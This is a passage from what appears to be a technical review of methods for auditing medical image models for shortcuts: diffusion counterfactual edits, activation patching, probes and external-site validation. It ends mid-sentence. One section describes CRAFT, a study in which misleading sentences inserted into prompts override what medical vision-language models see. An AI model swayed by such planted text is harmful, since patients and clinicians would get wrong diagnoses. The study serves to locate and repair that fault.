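A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes each image *x*₀ with random noise *ε*. At step *t*, the mixture is

*xₜ* = √*aₜ* · *x*₀ + √(1 − *aₜ*) · *ε*

where *aₜ* falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the last mixture is practically pure noise. The network receives *xₜ* with a text description of the image and learns to predict *ε*. To make a new image, the program starts from noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise and repeats. To edit an existing image, it adds noise to the original and then removes it with a new description, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common way for radiologists to describe a normal chest X-ray.

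At each step, the program usually makes one prediction with the description, *ε*₁, and one without it, *ε*₀. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

*ε* = *ε*₀ + *w*(*ε*₁ − *ε*₀)

A larger *w* makes the image match the description more closely. But the description affects the whole image, and a diffusion model learns the same correlations from its training images as a classifier does. If most collapsed lungs in those images came with drains, a request to remove the collapse may remove the drain as well, so the test no longer isolates the collapse. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows an example in which the researchers asked four earlier editors to add oedema (fluid in the lung tissue). Three also changed the patient's apparent race, and the fourth changed the apparent age.

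A program can limit such side effects by using a mask to restrict changes while it generates the image, or to paste the original pixels back afterwards. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, built an editor that does both, because a restricted change can still spread outside the mask in later generation steps. In regions that should have stayed the same, pasting reduced the average error from 0.0190 to 0.0075, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Of 2,400 edits, 93.5% made the requested change without altering anything else or spoiling the image. A version that used only pasting did just 1.7 percentage points worse. Both methods require the mask to be in the right place.

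In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, eye specialists could hardly tell diffusion-edited images from real ones. However, a realistic edit can still change more than one thing in the image.

### Erasing the disease and keeping the cue

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses an *edit mask* to cover the disease and a *keep mask* to cover whatever must not change, such as a drain. It applies the text description only inside the edit mask, with a high *w* of 15, and restores the keep area from the original after every step. Outside both masks, it can adjust the image slightly, without using a description, to avoid a visible seam. The researchers trained the diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays from three collections.

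They first recreated the COVID-19 problem that DeGrave and colleagues had described. They trained a classifier on positive X-rays from Spain and negative ones from an American hospital, and it was right 99.1% of the time on held-out X-rays from the same sources. They then erased the disease from the Spanish X-rays and kept everything outside the disease boxes, including the side markers. An automatic quality filter left 2,774 edited images, all of which should count as negative, but the classifier labeled only 5.5% of them negative.

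The second test used a collection in which only 1% of the X-rays showed a drain without a collapsed lung. A classifier trained on it was right 93.3% of the time. The real test set had 16 patients with a drain and no collapse, too few for a reliable result, so the researchers made more than 600 such images by erasing the collapse from X-rays of treated patients. The classifier's accuracy on these images was 17.9%. With edited images, an audit can test a model on patients who are rare in the hospital's own data before the model is used on them in practice.

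The main worry is that both classifiers mostly kept their old answers because the program had not fully erased the disease. The researchers checked this with classifiers that had less reason to rely on the cue. For COVID-19, they trained one on positive and negative X-rays that both came from Spain. It was right 74.4% of the time on the real test set and 76.0% on the edited images. For collapsed lung, they trained one to outline the collapse and the drain as well as to classify the image. It was right 93.7% of the time on real images and 81.7% on edited ones. If much of the disease had remained, these classifiers should have reported it far more often. The 12-point drop could come from imperfect erasing or, as the researchers think more likely, from some remaining reliance on drains.

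The editor needed the masks to change only the intended finding. When the researchers used a text description alone, it also removed the drain, changed the side markers and reduced the contrast. They also tried an existing method that draws its own mask. Its masks for collapsed lungs had a Dice score (overlap) of only 18% with those drawn by experts, and often included the drain. An auditor therefore needs hand-drawn masks, which are expensive.

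The tool can also add objects, which is useful for testing models that outline organs. Adding pacemakers to mostly healthy X-rays lowered the Dice score of one lung-outlining model from 97.4% to 85.0%, partly because the model drew the edge of the lung around the pacemaker. A model trained on more varied patients dropped from 95.5% to 87.3%.

Pérez-García and colleagues concede that their method can test only cues that somebody already suspects. They also warn that their quality filter is a model and may be biased. The weak classifiers were research models trained on deliberately lopsided data, so the experiments show that the method detects severe shortcuts but don't establish whether it would detect mild ones.

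### Erasing the cue and keeping the disease

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) edits the suspected cue instead. Its program, FastDiME, needs no hand-drawn mask. A separate classifier detects the cue, such as a pacemaker, and at each step the program adjusts the image to lower that classifier's score, with a penalty for straying from the original. From halfway through, it also compares the edited image with the original and undoes the changes wherever the two differ only slightly. Running the program in the opposite direction adds a pacemaker. Editing 1,000 photographs of faces took 46 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the method FastDiME is based on.

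To check whether the edits could measure reliance on a cue, the researchers trained classifiers on sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased patients had the cue. The 50% set was balanced, so the cue gave no information about the disease. They then added the cue to test images that lacked it and removed it from those that had it. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of disease, ignoring direction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

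| Disease | Cue | 100% set | 75% set | 50% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The classifiers with the strongest bias reacted most in all three tasks. But the classifiers in the 50% column also reacted, even though they had no reason to learn the cue. For pacemakers, their upward and downward changes almost cancelled out, which suggests that small accidental changes elsewhere in the image caused them. Without a balanced model for comparison, a result of 0.10 for rulers would be hard to interpret, because editing may produce 0.09 in any model.

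The direction of the edit also mattered. In the most biased collapsed-lung classifier, adding a drain raised the predicted probability by 0.22 on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, so an auditor who only removed drains would have seen little sign of the bias. Perhaps the program is better at adding a convincing drain than at erasing every trace of a long tube.

As with RadEdit, the program may change the disease along with the cue. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the cue detector only on diseased patients, so that it could not learn to detect the cue from the presence of disease. They admit that some edits still change more than they should.

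Some cues affect the whole image, so no mask can isolate them. One is the direction of the X-ray beam, which often differs between patients who can stand and those who are too ill to. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained an editor, RadCF, that can redraw an X-ray as if the beam had come from the other side. They also trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, each on data with a stronger link between beam direction and disease than the last. Changing the direction altered 11% of the predictions when there was no link and 47% when the link was strongest. All ten classifiers had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.84 on real X-rays, so an ordinary test on data with the same bias would have given little reason to suspect a problem.

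The 11% is again a baseline for the effect of editing itself. In the group's checks of RadCF, another classifier found the same effusion status before and after an edit to the beam direction in only 73% of cases. That classifier makes mistakes, but the edits probably also altered some effusions by accident.

### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

Researchers can also use an image editor to test whether a model confuses one disease with another. Cooke and colleagues built an editor called RoentMod by combining two existing programs without further training. It works from a text description alone. They prompted it to add each of eight findings to 100 normal chest X-rays, and a radiologist and a radiology resident each examined 400 of the resulting images. The two readers judged 93% realistic. Six of the findings appeared in 89–99% of the cases where they were requested. The researchers dropped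 the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70%.

The researchers then tested four publicly available models. In all four, adding one finding also changed the scores for findings the edit was not meant to add. Ark+, the least affected model, raised its scores for all other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points when RoentMod added a lung mass. The researchers conclude that the models treat signs of any illness as evidence for every illness.

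This may be true, but the edits were not clean enough to prove it. For most other findings, readers saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the edited images. They saw one in 92% of the images with added oedema, where it makes medical sense. When an edited image does show an enlarged heart, a model is right to raise its score for that finding. The researchers also compared edited images with untouched originals, so part of the effect could have come from the model reacting to traces of editing. Asking the editor for a normal X-ray and measuring the change would help to separate that reaction from the rest of the effect. The reader study also lacked a control, because it included no real images to show how often readers would call a genuine X-ray artificial.

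Some indirect evidence supports the conclusion. When the researchers added edited images to a new model's training data, its AUC improved by 1–11% for five of six findings on X-rays from other hospitals.

### Adding control edits

Editing disturbs a model even when the edit should not matter. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Bhaskar Gurram, an independent researcher, measures that disturbance and subtracts it. The main test has 219 images with a lesion that experts had outlined and 288 without one. They come from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, brain MRI and a mixed set of CT and MRI scans. The model answers a question such as "Is there a polyp?" about several versions of each image:

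1. For the *erasure*, Gurram expands the outline of the lesion by 5 pixels and fills the area with LaMa. The right answer becomes "no".
2. For the *control edit*, the same shape moves to a random place elsewhere on the tissue, and LaMa fills that area instead. The lesion is intact, so the right answer is still "yes".
3. For the *ring control*, the tool fills a ring of the same area that starts 2 pixels outside the lesion. This exposes a model that denies a lesion whenever it detects editing close to it.

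The images without a lesion, or *natural negatives*, are unedited. They reveal whether a model gives the right answer after an erasure only because it detects the editing. Gurram also repeats the erasures and control edits with TELEA and Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose diffusion model. These *held-out tools* were not used to train Gurram's own model. Automatic checks reject an erasure if the area still stands out from its surroundings or if an edit detector flags it.

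Gurram's main measure is the *Evidence Sensitivity Gap* (ESG). A model may deny the finding or refer the case to a doctor, and the ESG compares how often it does either after the two edits:

ESG = *P*(denies or refers | erasure) − *P*(denies or refers | control edit)

Suppose a model denies the finding or refers the case in 55 of 100 cases after the erasure and in 12 of 100 after the control edit. Its ESG is 0.55 − 0.12 = 0.43. A model that always denies the finding scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always reports it scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that denies the finding whenever it detects an edit also scores 0, because it reacts to both edits equally.

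The ESG also depends on how well a model detects lesions. If a model misses 20 of 100 intact lesions, it also reports those 20 as absent after the control edit, so its ESG cannot exceed 0.80. A low score can therefore mean that the model's output does not depend on the lesion, or that the model fails to detect small lesions.

Training a model on erasures without control edits can create a new shortcut. Gurram trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erasures, control edits and healthy images. An early version trained on erasures without control edits reported 43.2% of intact lesions as absent when TELEA had filled a patch elsewhere in the image. It had learned to associate edited images with healthy patients. Adding control edits to its training reduced the rate to 16.0%. The rate was 23.2% with the full recipe, which also included artificially inserted lesions.

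The ring control revealed a smaller problem. After ring edits made with LaMa, an early version of the model with the full recipe denied 7.7% of the lesions it had found before, compared with 4.2% after edits further away. This difference could be chance. With TELEA, the figures were 20.3% and 12.6%, and most of the denials after ring edits were on chest X-rays. When Gurram erased lesions with LaMa and then restored their original pixels, denials fell from 87% to 7%, so the model was mainly responding to the lesions.

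### How the leading models did

Gurram tested nine leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 31 October 2026. The models answered correctly on 83–89% of the images with the lesion intact, but also reported 41–62% of the erased findings. The table shows four of these models, with MedScope-4B and an older open model for comparison.

| Model | Finding reported after erasure | Finding reported on healthy images | ESG |
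|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.5% | 24.7% | 0.146 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows why the control edit is necessary. It had the best result on erased lesions, reporting the fewest, but it answered correctly on only 14% of the images with an intact lesion.

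Different prompts and settings did not solve the problem. Gurram tested three of the commercial models on 150 of the cases with more cautious instructions, worked examples, more reasoning, or a plain question without tools, and also gave two of them higher image resolution. The models still reported between 37% and 66% of the erased findings.

MedScope-4B had an advantage because its training used the same eraser as this test and images from the same collections. The editing tools held out of its training give a fairer comparison, on 125 of the cases. With Stable Diffusion, MedScope-4B reported 17.6% of the erased findings and Gemini 4 Argon reported 40.0%. With TELEA, the rates were closer, at 7.2% and 8.8%, probably because Gemini detected the smooth patches as edits. Gemini's ESG on the TELEA images was 0.56, against 0.66 for MedScope-4B. MedScope-4B was ahead with every tool, but the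 size of its lead depended heavily on which tool was used.

The edited images, rather than the extra training itself, seem to explain why the model reported few erased findings. When Gurram left them out of the first training stage, the model reported 68% of the erased findings, compared with 13% when they were included. Replacing them with additional healthy images, so that "no" was the right answer equally often, didn't help.

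### What doctors saw in the erased images

All these figures are valid only if erasing a lesion removes it from the image. To check this, Gurram showed 128 images to two trainee physicians, one in internal medicine and one in radiology, each with a year's experience. The set had 32 images each of intact lesions, erased lesions, control edits and healthy patients. The readers did not know which was which, and they could barely tell edited images from unedited ones, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.55.

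Readers reported the finding in 35 of 64 reads (54.7%) of images from which it had been erased, above the 10% limit Gurram had set in advance. They also reported a finding in 23 of 64 reads (36%) of healthy images, so some of the 54.7% must be over-reading rather than a fault in the erasures. Both rates varied with the type of image.

| Type of image | Reads with a finding, erased | Reads with a finding, healthy | Erased findings reported by the nine models |
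|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 45% |
| Breast ultrasound | 10 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 71% |
| Chest X-ray | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 60% |
| Brain MRI | 8 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 46% |
| Mixed CT and MRI | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 49% |

The reads support the erasures best in colonoscopy, where both rates are low. A polyp is a compact growth on an otherwise fairly uniform surface, so filling it in may well remove every visible sign of it. In the mixed CT and MRI set, the readers reported findings on healthy images so often that the comparison is weak evidence. Erasing a brain tumour may leave the swelling around it, and a mask that misses part of a lesion leaves the rest visible. The readers gave no reasons, so these explanations are guesses. A majority of readers judged that a finding remained in 13 of the erased images. For 4 of those, the question was whether there was any abnormality,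 so another disease would have made "yes" correct.

The 41–62% is therefore not the rate at which these models invent findings. Applying the ESG formula to the readers' own answers, with "cannot tell" counted as a referral, gives about 0.36, in the middle of the range for the commercial models. The models also tended to report findings on the same images as the readers. They reported one 82% of the time on the 13 erasures in which the readers still saw something, and 36% of the time on the other 19. Roughly three fifths of the findings they reported on these 32 images were therefore on those 13. On the 10 erasures that both readers considered clean, the models reported a finding 26% of the time, with a margin of error from 10% to 42%.

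The colonoscopy result is the best evidence that the problem is real. The nine models found 96% of the intact polyps but still reported 45% of the 83 erased ones, while MedScope-4B reported 1%. But this evidence depends on two trainees, who each read six erased colonoscopy images. Gurram has begun a larger study of 212 images with certified radiologists and endoscopists.

The doubtful erasures also affect the result for MedScope-4B. Its training labelled every erased image as free of the lesion, so it may have learned to ignore any signs of disease that remained. It reported the erased lesion in none of the 10 images with clean erasures and in 4 of the 13 with doubtful ones. A low rate could therefore partly reflect a failure to recognise remaining disease. The model did miss every collapsed lung in one external test, though probably because its training had included very few.

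Even with perfect erasures, the ESG would show only that an answer doesn't depend on the lesion, not what it does depend on. The question prior is a likely cause, but it can't easily explain the whole result, because Gemini 4 Argon reported a finding on 9% of the healthy images and 41% of the erased ones, although the questions were of the same kind. The two groups contain different proportions of each type of image, which may account for some of the difference. The rest must come from something in the erased images, such as remains of the lesion, a second disease or a shortcut. An auditor would have to edit each possible cause in turn to find out which, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the side markers.

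## Causal patching: tracing the decision inside the model

Occlusion and counterfactual edits change the image's pixels and measure how the answer changes. *Causal patching*, also called activation patching or causal tracing, instead changes the model's internal activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. An auditor copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. In principle, this can locate the step at which a chest drain or a side marker starts to influence the decision. So far, researchers have mostly used the method on everyday photographs.

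### Three runs and a recovered share

The auditor runs the model three times with the same question:

1. In the *clean run*, the model receives the original image, and the auditor saves its activations.
2. In the *corrupted run*, the model receives a version of the image that no longer supports the answer, for example one covered in random noise.
3. In the *patched run*, the model receives the corrupted image again, but the auditor overwrites one chosen activation with its saved value from the clean run.

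The result is the share of the lost score that this activation brings back:

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose a VLM gives a probability of 0.90 for collapsed lung on an X-ray that shows both the collapse and a drain. Adding noise lowers the probability to 0.10, a gap of 0.80. The auditor then restores different image tokens at the first layer.

| Tokens restored | Probability of collapsed lung | Recovered share |
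|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 |
| Those over the collapse | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Those over the drain | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| All image tokens | 0.90 | 1 |

In this invented case, the drain influences the answer much more than the collapse does. In real results, the share can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it means little when the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is small. If the clean score is 0.52 and the corrupted score is 0.50, an accidental increase of 0.02 looks like a full recovery.

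An auditor can patch one token at one layer, a group of tokens, a whole layer, or a single *attention head*, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each measurement needs its own run of the model, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM used in many of these studies, turns an image into 576 tokens, and its smaller version has 32 layers. Testing each of these tokens at every layer would take 18,432 runs for one image.

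The auditor also needs the model's weights, which buyers of commercial products seldom get. The patching studies below all used models with downloadable weights. For a closed product, only the developer, or an inspector with the developer's cooperation, could run such a study.

### Influential tokens outside the target

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested whether the most influential tokens lie over the target object. They began with CLIP, an older OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image. Each image came with a description of the target, such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and a box around it. They added noise to the image, restored one token at one layer and computed the recovered share. They also computed each token's *intersection over union* (IoU) with the box, which is the area the token's patch and the box share, divided by the total area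 they cover.

Across 100 samples, the correlation between recovered share and IoU was 0.062, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In one example, a token with an IoU of only 0.049 recovered 72% of the lost score, and several other highly ranked tokens lay entirely outside the box. The researchers then tested six larger VLMs, including versions of LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL, with two ways of corrupting the image, and found correlations between −0.02 and 0.09. They conclude that a token can strongly affect the answer without corresponding to the region the question is about.

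In a medical model, this could mean that the evidence comes from outside the relevant region. But the correlation only weakly supports that, partly because a single patch is much smaller than most objects, so its IoU is low even when it lies wholly inside the box. If the box is 20 times the patch's size, the IoU is 1/20, or 0.05, so the token in the example could have been entirely inside the box.

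The correlation can also be close to zero when all the evidence comes from the relevant region. Suppose an image has 576 patches, the box covers a quarter of them, and the answer depends on a single patch inside the box. The other 143 patches in the box then have a recovered share of zero, like all the patches outside it, and the correlation is only 0.07. Comparing the share of the total effect that falls inside the box with the box's share of the image would be more informative.

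The researchers came closer to such a comparison by counting, for each model, how many tokens were among both those with the highest recovered share and those with the highest IoU. Each list apparently had ten tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, the lists had about two tokens in common, compared with 0.17 (10 × 10 / 576) expected by chance. In InternVL and SmolVLM, they shared fewer than 0.1 tokens on average, so the models may well differ in this respect.

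A second problem is that patches mix information, as Shi and colleagues observed, so the information in a token may not come from that token's place in the grid. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme form of this in DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. About 2% of the tokens had activations roughly ten times as large as the rest, and these outliers tended to lie on plain background. Simple classifiers trained to identify the type of aircraft in a photograph from one token were right 17% of the time with an ordinary token and 79% with an outlier. A token's position was harder to predict from an outlier, with 23% accuracy compared with 42% for an ordinary token. The model had evidently reused these background tokens to store information about the whole image.

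Patching could therefore make an empty patch of sky appear to contain information about the aircraft. Darcet and colleagues found similar outliers in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, so outliers may also have affected the results in *Where To Look?*. In LLaVA-1.5, patching the single most influential token recovered an average of 95% of the lost score under one type of corruption. One small patch of pixels would rarely contain enough information to do that, so the token probably held information from elsewhere in the image.

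The outliers disappeared when Darcet and colleagues trained models with *registers*, a few extra tokens that belong to no image patch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) presents a similar fix that needs no retraining. An auditor could apply it and repeat the patching to see whether the influential background tokens disappear.

Mixing can't explain the whole result, because the correlation in CLIP was also low in the early layers, where tokens have exchanged little information. The low correlation there must come from the IoU measure, from real reliance on the surroundings, or from both. An auditor who finds an influential token outside the relevant region can cover the pixels at that spot and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the pixels probably matter. If it doesn't, the token may have been storing information from elsewhere, or another cue could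 have replaced the covered one.

### Information that stays near the object

Other experiments suggest that much of the information about an object does stay near its own tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that replaced chosen image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, after the encoder had mixed them, with an average token computed from 50,000 photographs, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

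| Tokens replaced | Average number | Describing the image | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Tokens ranked highest by an attribution method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Outlier (register) tokens | 3 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Replacing only the 13 or so tokens over the object had a much smaller effect, so some of the information had spread to neighboring tokens. Replacing the outlier tokens had little effect, but there were only about three per image.

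*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. InternVL-3.5 named the object in 83% of cases. That rate fell to 33% when the researchers replaced the object's tokens, which made up 10–13% of the total, but stayed at 83% when they replaced a random 16% of all tokens. Replacing the outliers had no effect.

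These studies remove many tokens together, so they are better at detecting information that several tokens share than *Where To Look?*, which restores one token at a time. But both teams first discarded the images that would interest an auditor most, those in which the model still recognised a hidden object using evidence from its surroundings. Neo and colleagues kept only images in which the model failed to identify the object once noise covered it. Schaumlöffel and colleagues erased each object with an inpainting program and kept only the cases in which the model no longer reported it. The results therefore show where the information is when a model depends on the object, but not how often that happens.

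### Choosing what to patch

Researchers who study text-only language models often patch just the last token, where the model generates its answer. Doing this with VLMs can give a badly misleading result. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. They saved the activations from a picture of a yellow banana and inserted them while the model processed the blue one.

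Researchers tested nine models on 100 pictures each. When they patched only the last token, 90–98% of the answers stayed the same. When they patched all the tokens at the same layer, 60–84% of the answers changed from the visible colour to the usual one. Image tokens alone produced 70–100% of this effect, and text tokens almost none. An auditor who patched only the last token could wrongly conclude that the image hardly matters.

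Patching the last token can still help find the components that determine whether the answer follows the image or the model's general knowledge. To do this, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the image the same and changes only the prompt.

For some tasks, the text tokens matter more. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that information from an image can reach the last token either directly from the image tokens or through the question's tokens. They replaced the activations of the question's tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B with those from a different photograph. When the task was to name an object, 3% of the answers matched the other photograph, compared with 91% when the task was to say where one object was in relation to another.

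Adding a list of possible answers to the prompt made the model rely more on the second route when naming objects. A question about which lung contains fluid may therefore need a different patching test from a question about whether any fluid is present. The auditor should also use the prompt the hospital will use.

Salazar and colleagues also found that a model can switch routes during a test. Patching had shown that the model normally names objects by the direct route, in which the last token reads the image tokens. When they blocked this route, accuracy did not fall, because the model used the other route instead. Noise can have a similar effect. When the researchers gave the model a noise image and restored only the question's tokens, it still named 82% of the objects in photographs correctly. They therefore recommend caution with corrupted images, and for their main tests they used pairs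 of real images with different correct answers. Because *Where To Look?* used noise and blur, its results for the larger VLMs may partly reflect what these models do when their usual route fails.

Recovered shares can't be added up either. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, patched five VLMs while asking about objects that were missing from the picture but common in similar scenes. On average, restoring a group of components together had only 32% of the summed effect of restoring each one separately. The components evidently carry overlapping information, so switching off one of them may change nothing, a problem occlusion also has.

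### Information that is present but perhaps unused

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations without changing the model. If a probe can separate X-rays with a drain from those without one, the activations contain information about drains, but the model may not use that information to reach its answer. Patching tests directly whether it does, by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the answer.

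A model can encode an object's colour and still give an answer that doesn't match it, as the blue bananas show. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained probes to read an object's colour from the activations. A tenth of the way through each of the seven smaller models, the probes already had AUCs of at least 0.86. Their confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". Similarly, detecting a collapsed lung with a probe doesn't prove that the model based its diagnosis on the lung.

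*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) looked for signs that MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, relies on chest drains. The researchers attached 17 probes along the depth of its convolutional image encoder and trained each one to detect collapsed lungs in ChestX-ray14. They then compared each probe's confidence for patients with and without drains.

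The confidence curves stayed low and close together until the thirteenth of the encoder's 16 blocks. After that, confidence rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a collapsed lung and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among patients without a collapse, confidence was higher for those with a drain. Earlier research with artificial cues found that a small local cue, such as a red square, shows up in the later layers, while noise spread over the whole image shows up earlier. The team therefore considers the late rise consistent with a shortcut based on drains.

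There are several reasons to doubt this. A collapsed lung is also a local feature, so a network that detects the disease itself might show the same late rise. Confidence here means the distance from a probability of 0.5 in either direction, so the higher values for healthy patients with drains could even mean that the probe gave them a lower probability of disease. The AUC was 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without them, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in another network on the same collection.

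The drain labels were also unreliable. Software had supplied them for patients without a collapse, and it had missed a visible drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected. The predictions also came from the newly trained probes, not from MedCLIP's own way of answering. The study gives a developer a reason to run an intervention, such as erasing the drain, but the developer would still need to run it.

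### Patching medical models with CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a medical audit by patching. It studies two failures in medical VLMs. In one, a misleading sentence overrides what the image shows. In the other, the model gives a diagnosis even though a black mask hides the region it needs.

For each misleading sentence, the researchers saved the activations from a run without the sentence and restored them one layer at a time in a run with it. In Hulu-Med 4B, an open medical VLM, restoring layers across a broad middle band moved the answer back towards the correct one. The researchers then switched off the attention heads in this band one by one, looking for heads that increased the effect of the sentence but mattered little otherwise. They chose 6 of the model's 1,152 heads.

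On VQA-RAD, the set of radiology questions, Hulu-Med 4B followed a misleading sentence placed before the question in 45% of cases. Switching off the six heads reduced this to 14%, while switching off six random heads reduced it only to 41%. The method worked less well when the misleading sentence came immediately before the answer, where the rate fell only from 98% to 70%.

For the masked images, the researchers found the important layers by weakening each one rather than by patching. They told the model it could answer "unknown", and on SLAKE, another medical question set, Hulu-Med 4B did so in 38% of cases before the intervention and 65% after it. On unmasked images that the models had originally answered correctly, accuracy fell by 7 to 11 percentage points in the three models compared, although the paper describes the side effects as minimal. In the test with misleading sentences, it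 fell by only 2 to 4 points. Switching off random heads did more harm in both tests.

CRAFT shows that patching can help locate a known fault in a medical model, and that knowing the location can help repair it. But the researchers created both faults themselves, and neither is an image shortcut. When a model names a disease hidden by a black mask, it could be relying on the question's wording, a drain or a site signature, and CRAFT doesn't distinguish between these. The repaired model would also need its own audit, because switching off heads changes how it answers other questions.

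### Has patching exposed a clinical shortcut?

There appears to be no published case in which patching exposed a clinical shortcut before a model was in use. The nearest result comes from a different method, which ranks the visual concepts behind a model's answers. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a supplementary experiment in which researchers asked a model to separate normal from abnormal X-rays in CheXpert. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which matched images with pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These devices show that doctors were already worried about the patient. The experiment used a public research collection and was not a check on a product before its release.

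*Circuit tracing* is a newer way to follow a decision through a model without patching every component separately. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) applied it to the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the family on which MedGemma is based. They trained small networks to imitate part of each layer with a limited number of features, then traced paths through these features from image patches to words. In their examples, the paths for descriptive words led back to sensible parts of the photograph. When the question was an arithmetic sum and the photograph was irrelevant, removing the top-ranked image patches made almost no difference.

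The researchers also tried to predict invented content from the shape of the paths. On 150 answers, the AUC was 0.68, which is too low for deciding whether to trust a report. They didn't test medical images.

Clinical cases are probably lacking partly because patching needs two inputs that differ only in the suspected cue. To test for a drain, an auditor could run the model on an X-ray with a drain and on a copy with the drain edited out. Comparing the two answers already shows whether the drain matters. Patching can then show where in the model the drain has its effect, which is more useful to a developer who wants to fix the model than to a hospital deciding whether to buy it. If the two X-rays come from different patients, patching can't isolate the drain, for the same reason that swapping whole images can't.

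An auditor who uses noise instead of an edited copy doesn't have to suspect a particular cue in advance. If influential tokens cluster over the corner of an X-ray, the auditor has good reason to look for a marker there, but would still have to cover or swap the marker to confirm that it affects the answer.

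## Testing at hospitals the model has never seen

*External-site validation* means testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. It can be done without access to the model's internals, which patching requires, or a suspected cue, which a counterfactual edit requires. If the model relies on a shortcut that works only at the training hospitals, its score should fall at a new one. But the score can also fall for other reasons, and some shortcuts work at the new hospital too, so the choice of hospital matters a great deal.

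### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

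The researchers trained the same kind of network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both. They used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. The table shows the AUCs.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

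The network trained on data from both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on a pooled test set of new patients from those systems and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. At a threshold that catches 95% of pneumonias, its specificity was 71% on the pooled test set and 23% in Indiana.

The network trained on both hospitals had a pooled AUC of 0.931, but it scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when the researchers tested it on each hospital separately. The pooled score is higher because it includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals, which are easy for a network that can recognise the hospital. An auditor could have discovered this without the Indiana data by asking for a separate AUC for each hospital. The network also scored highest of the three in Indiana, although the margins of error overlap. The fall from 0.931 therefore shows that the pooled score was inflated, and doesn't show that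 pooling made the network worse for new patients.

### What the hospital alone predicts

A baseline that knows only the hospital shows how much inflation is possible. It gives every Mount Sinai patient the same high score and every NIH patient the same low score. Let *p* be the share of all diseased cases that come from Mount Sinai, the high-prevalence site, and *q* the share of all healthy cases that come from there. Pairing a random diseased case with a random healthy one has three possible outcomes:

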